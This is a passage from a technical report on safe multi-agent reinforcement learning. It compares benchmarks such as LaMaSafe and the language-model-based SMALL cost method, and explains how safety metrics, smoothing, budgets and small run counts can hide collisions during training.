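In particle worlds, the agents are small bodies that accelerate across a plane and have to avoid obstacles and one another. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* uses six such tasks, including forming a triangle and catching a randomly moving prey. The paper describes a collision cost for contact with obstacles or other agents, but its printed formula assigns a cost of 10 only to contact with obstacles.

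| Environment | What the agents control | What counts as a violation | Do separate agents collide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Joints of a walking robot | Falling over, or coming near a wall or bomb | No |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Joints of robot arms | Gripper near the table, or peg in a forbidden area | No |
| Li and Azizan's tasks | Joints of a walking robot | Tipping over, speeding or hitting walls | No |
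| Particle worlds | Separate moving bodies | Contact with obstacles or other agents | Yes |
| Driving simulator of Xu and colleagues | Separate cars | Contact with other cars or the lane boundary | Yes |
| LaMaSafe | Separate robots or cars | Collisions, forbidden areas or broken traffic rules | Yes |

### LaMaSafe: constraints in ordinary language

Designers usually write cost functions by hand, which is a lot of work if there are many rules or the rules often change. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let people state the constraint in words instead. Their benchmark, LaMaSafe, has three environments:

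- In LaMaSafe-Grid, agents search a grid for target balls and avoid lava, water or grass, depending on the instruction. Two agents less than one cell apart count as colliding.
- In LaMaSafe-Goal, simulated robots move to targets past hazard zones and vases. Two robots less than 1 metre apart count as colliding.
- In LaMaSafe-Highway, five learning cars share a road with five other cars. The constraints are four rules from the UK Highway Code.

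Wang and colleagues also present a method called SMALL, which turns an instruction into a cost:

1. A large language model shortens the instruction to a plain summary, such as avoiding collisions and the blue zone.
2. A hand-written program describes in words what each agent observes.
3. BERT, an older and smaller language model, converts the summary and the description into vectors. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune it so that constraints with similar meanings get similar vectors.
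4. Another language model judges whether the agent is violating the constraint and outputs 1 or 0.
5. The predicted cost is this output times a score for how well the two vectors match. If the score is 0.6, a step judged to be a violation costs 0.6 and any other step costs nothing.

The agents then learn with MAPPO or HAPPO and a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost. They never receive the true violation counts, which Wang and colleagues use only for evaluation. The table shows results for two Ant robots in the easiest version of LaMaSafe-Goal.

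| Method | Reward | Cost of true violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, which doesn't learn from costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random vectors instead of the instruction | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the judgement in step 4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three quarters and reward by 7%. The safety benefit disappeared with random vectors, so the meaning of the instruction matters. But if the language model overlooks a type of violation, the agents aren't penalized for it and have no reason to avoid it. Wang and colleagues state that SMALL provides no formal guarantee. They compared it only with agents that don't learn from costs, so the results don't show how it would perform against a hand-written cost function.

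Some of the reported numbers are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the reward in LaMaSafe-Goal as the negative of the distance to the goal, so it can't be above zero, yet all the rewards in the table are positive. In LaMaSafe-Highway, the environment adds a cost of 5 for a collision and 1 for a broken rule, while the evaluation supposedly adds 1 for every violation. With either method, readers can't tell from a total cost of 20 how many cars crashed.

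### What each measure can hide

Most papers use one or two of the following measures.

| Measure | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost curve | Average cost per episode, plotted over training | The total, and rare but very bad episodes |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 3 of 100 episodes | The number of violations in each bad episode |
| Collisions per km | 0.05 | How far and how fast the cars drove |
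| Total violations up to the end of training | 2,000 collisions | When they happened and how severe they were |
| Safe success | 36% of episodes reach the goal without a violation | Whether the other episodes ended in violations or in deadlock |
| Goals reached | 95% of robots | Collisions on the way |
| Filter interventions | 6% of actions changed | Whether the corrections were trivial or prevented a crash |

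The share of episodes that are both safe and successful has to be counted directly, because it can't be calculated from separate figures for safety and success. If 90% of episodes are safe and 90% reach the goal, between 80% and 90% do both.

The unit can also change which policy ranks as safer. Suppose cars under one policy drive at 40 km/h and have 0.05 collisions per km, while cars under another drive at 20 km/h and have 0.08 collisions per km. The slower cars have more collisions per km but fewer per hour (1.6 against 2).

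When a filter prevents every collision, researchers can judge whether the policy is improving by the number and size of the filter's corrections, but not by the collision count. They should also count the steps in which the filter found no safe action, since the safety guarantee doesn't hold in those steps even if no collision occurs.

### The same final rate after ten times as many collisions

Suppose two teams of robots each train for 10,000 episodes. The table gives invented collision rates for four stages of training.

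| Episodes | Team A: collisions per 100 episodes | Team B: collisions per 100 episodes | Team A: collisions | Team B: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 11 | 59 | 110 | 590 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 1 | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 5,001 to 9,000 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| 9,001 to 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole run | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

A paper that tests only the final policies would report one collision per 100 episodes for each team. Cost curves would show how the teams differed during training, but readers would have to estimate the area under each curve to get the totals. $V_{+}$, from the second section, sums the expected cost above the budget, so it is not a count of collisions.

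The ranking can also depend on when training stops. In Li and Azizan's HalfCheetah tasks, MACPO had fewer violations than the other safe methods early in training, because those methods quickly learned to run too fast. The other methods later learned to stay within the limit, while MACPO never found a policy without violations. For example, if one method has 3 violations in every episode and another has 30 in each of the first 500 episodes and none afterwards, the first has the lower total before episode 5,000 and the higher total after it.

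### Why results are hard to compare

Test results can be much better or much worse than what happened in training, because many researchers switch off random exploration when they test a policy. Each agent then takes its most likely action. At the crossing from the first section, two robots that each go with probability 0.1 collide in 1% of training attempts. In tests, both always wait, so they never collide. If each goes with probability 0.6, they collide in 36% of training attempts and in every test.

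Smoothing hides short bursts of violations. If one episode has 50 collisions and the episodes around it have none, a curve that averages over 100 episodes peaks at 0.5 collisions per episode. Averaging over five training runs lowers the peak to 0.1 if the other four had no collisions.

Budgets vary even within one benchmark. Gu and colleagues allowed a cost of 0.2 in the Ant tasks, 5 in the HalfCheetah tasks and 30 in the peg task. Ignoring discounting, agents that exactly meet these budgets for 10,000 episodes accumulate 2,000, 50,000 and 300,000 unsafe steps, respectively. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a method "satisfies the constraint" unless they also know the budget.

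Two studies may also use the same robot for different tasks. MACPO brought costs close to zero in Gu and colleagues' experiments but not in Li and Azizan's, which changed the constraints. Li and Azizan also used settings that Gu and colleagues had tuned for the original tasks, which may have put MACPO at a disadvantage.

Some simulators end an episode at the first violation, which limits the count to one violation per episode. Li and Azizan let episodes continue after a violation, except for MACPO in the Ant tasks, where it otherwise failed to learn, so its violation counts in those tasks aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods.

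Most studies use only a few training runs. Wang and colleagues used three. Gu and colleagues used five, as did Li and Azizan. If a method fails in 20% of training runs, there is a 51% chance that three runs all succeed and a 33% chance that five do. An average over several runs can also hide one that went badly.

A score that combines task performance and safety can hide violations. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* plots a training score that adds the safety penalty to the task cost. If each collision adds a penalty of 10, a team with a task cost of 90 and one collision scores the same as a team with a task cost of 100 and no collisions. The paper also reports violation rates separately.

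Agents can also reduce violations by giving up on the task. Without the judgement in step 4, SMALL had slightly fewer violations but earned less than half the reward, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. In one of the particle worlds, MACPO's agents often retreated into corners instead of approaching their targets.

### Who counts violations during training

The table sorts some of the studies in this report by what they publish about training.

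| Published information about training | Studies |
|---|---|
| Total collisions | Sheebaelhamd and colleagues; ElSayed-Aly and colleagues; Gadipudi and colleagues (none) |
| Collision or safety rates during training | Xu and colleagues; *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* |
| Curves without a total | Gu and colleagues; Li and Azizan; Zhang and colleagues (Def-MARL) |
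| Tests at intervals, without exploration | Patel and Truong |
| Violation counts only from tests of learned policies | Wang and colleagues; *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*; Zheng and colleagues |

Recent papers do not consistently measure safety during training better than older ones. Two of the three studies that report totals date from 2021, while all three in the last row date from 2026.

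All the studies in the first two rows present filters, shields or controllers that correct actions during training. Their designers have a reason to count violations during training, because the methods are meant to prevent them. The studies in the other rows mostly aim for a safe final policy, so there is little data on how many violations a Lagrange multiplier or a trust-region method causes before it finds one. Designers need this number to choose between such a method and a filter.

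Even a total of constraint violations can leave out part of the learning process, such as the random episodes that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used to train their filter's prediction network.

### The statistics of zero collisions

If each episode has a collision with probability p, the probability of n episodes in a row without one is $(1-p)^n$. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

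$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate per episode |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Gadipudi and colleagues' policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.17% on the collision rate. These episodes came from six settings with 300 episodes each, so the bound applies only to the average rate over the settings. If the true rate were 1% in one setting and zero in the other five, the average would be 0.17%, and there would still be a 5% chance of observing no collisions.

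The bound for each setting alone is about 1%. To be 95% confident in all six bounds at once, each bound has to be about 1.6%. Only 1,200 of the episodes involved more than one robot, so the bound on the average rate for teams is 0.25%.

Researchers should apply this calculation to episodes, not time steps, because the steps within an episode aren't independent. For 300 episodes of 1,000 steps each, counting steps would give a bound of 0.001% per step. But two robots on separate sides of an arena can't collide in the next step, so thousands of such steps add almost no evidence.

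Claims about a training method need evidence from several training runs, because test episodes with one policy measure only that policy's safety. If five runs have no collisions, up to 45% of all such runs could still have at least one. With 20 collision-free runs, this limit falls to 14%. Xu and colleagues had no collisions in 20 runs when they fine-tuned their cars with the Backup-Horizon CBF, but these runs started from only ten policies, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 20 independent runs would provide.

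If collisions occur independently, a single training run with no collisions is compatible with an average of up to three per run, however many episodes the run contains.

### What a claim of training-time safety should report

A reader can check and compare such a claim only if the paper reports at least the following:

- **The violation:** the exact event and threshold, the budget if there is one, and whether a collision between two agents counts once or twice.
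- **The total:** all violations in the interactions from which the agents learned, with exploration on, including any earlier episodes that trained a model or filter.
- **The amount of training:** the number of episodes, steps or kilometres behind that total, and whether a violation ends the episode.
- **The distribution:** the total for each training run, the worst episode, and an unsmoothed curve or a count for each stage of training.
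- **The task:** safe success, or another measure that agents can't improve by standing still.
- **The filter, if there is one:** the number and size of its corrections, how often it found no safe action, and collisions with the filter on and off.
- **Zero counts:** the number of independent episodes and training runs in each setting, with the upper bound that follows from them.
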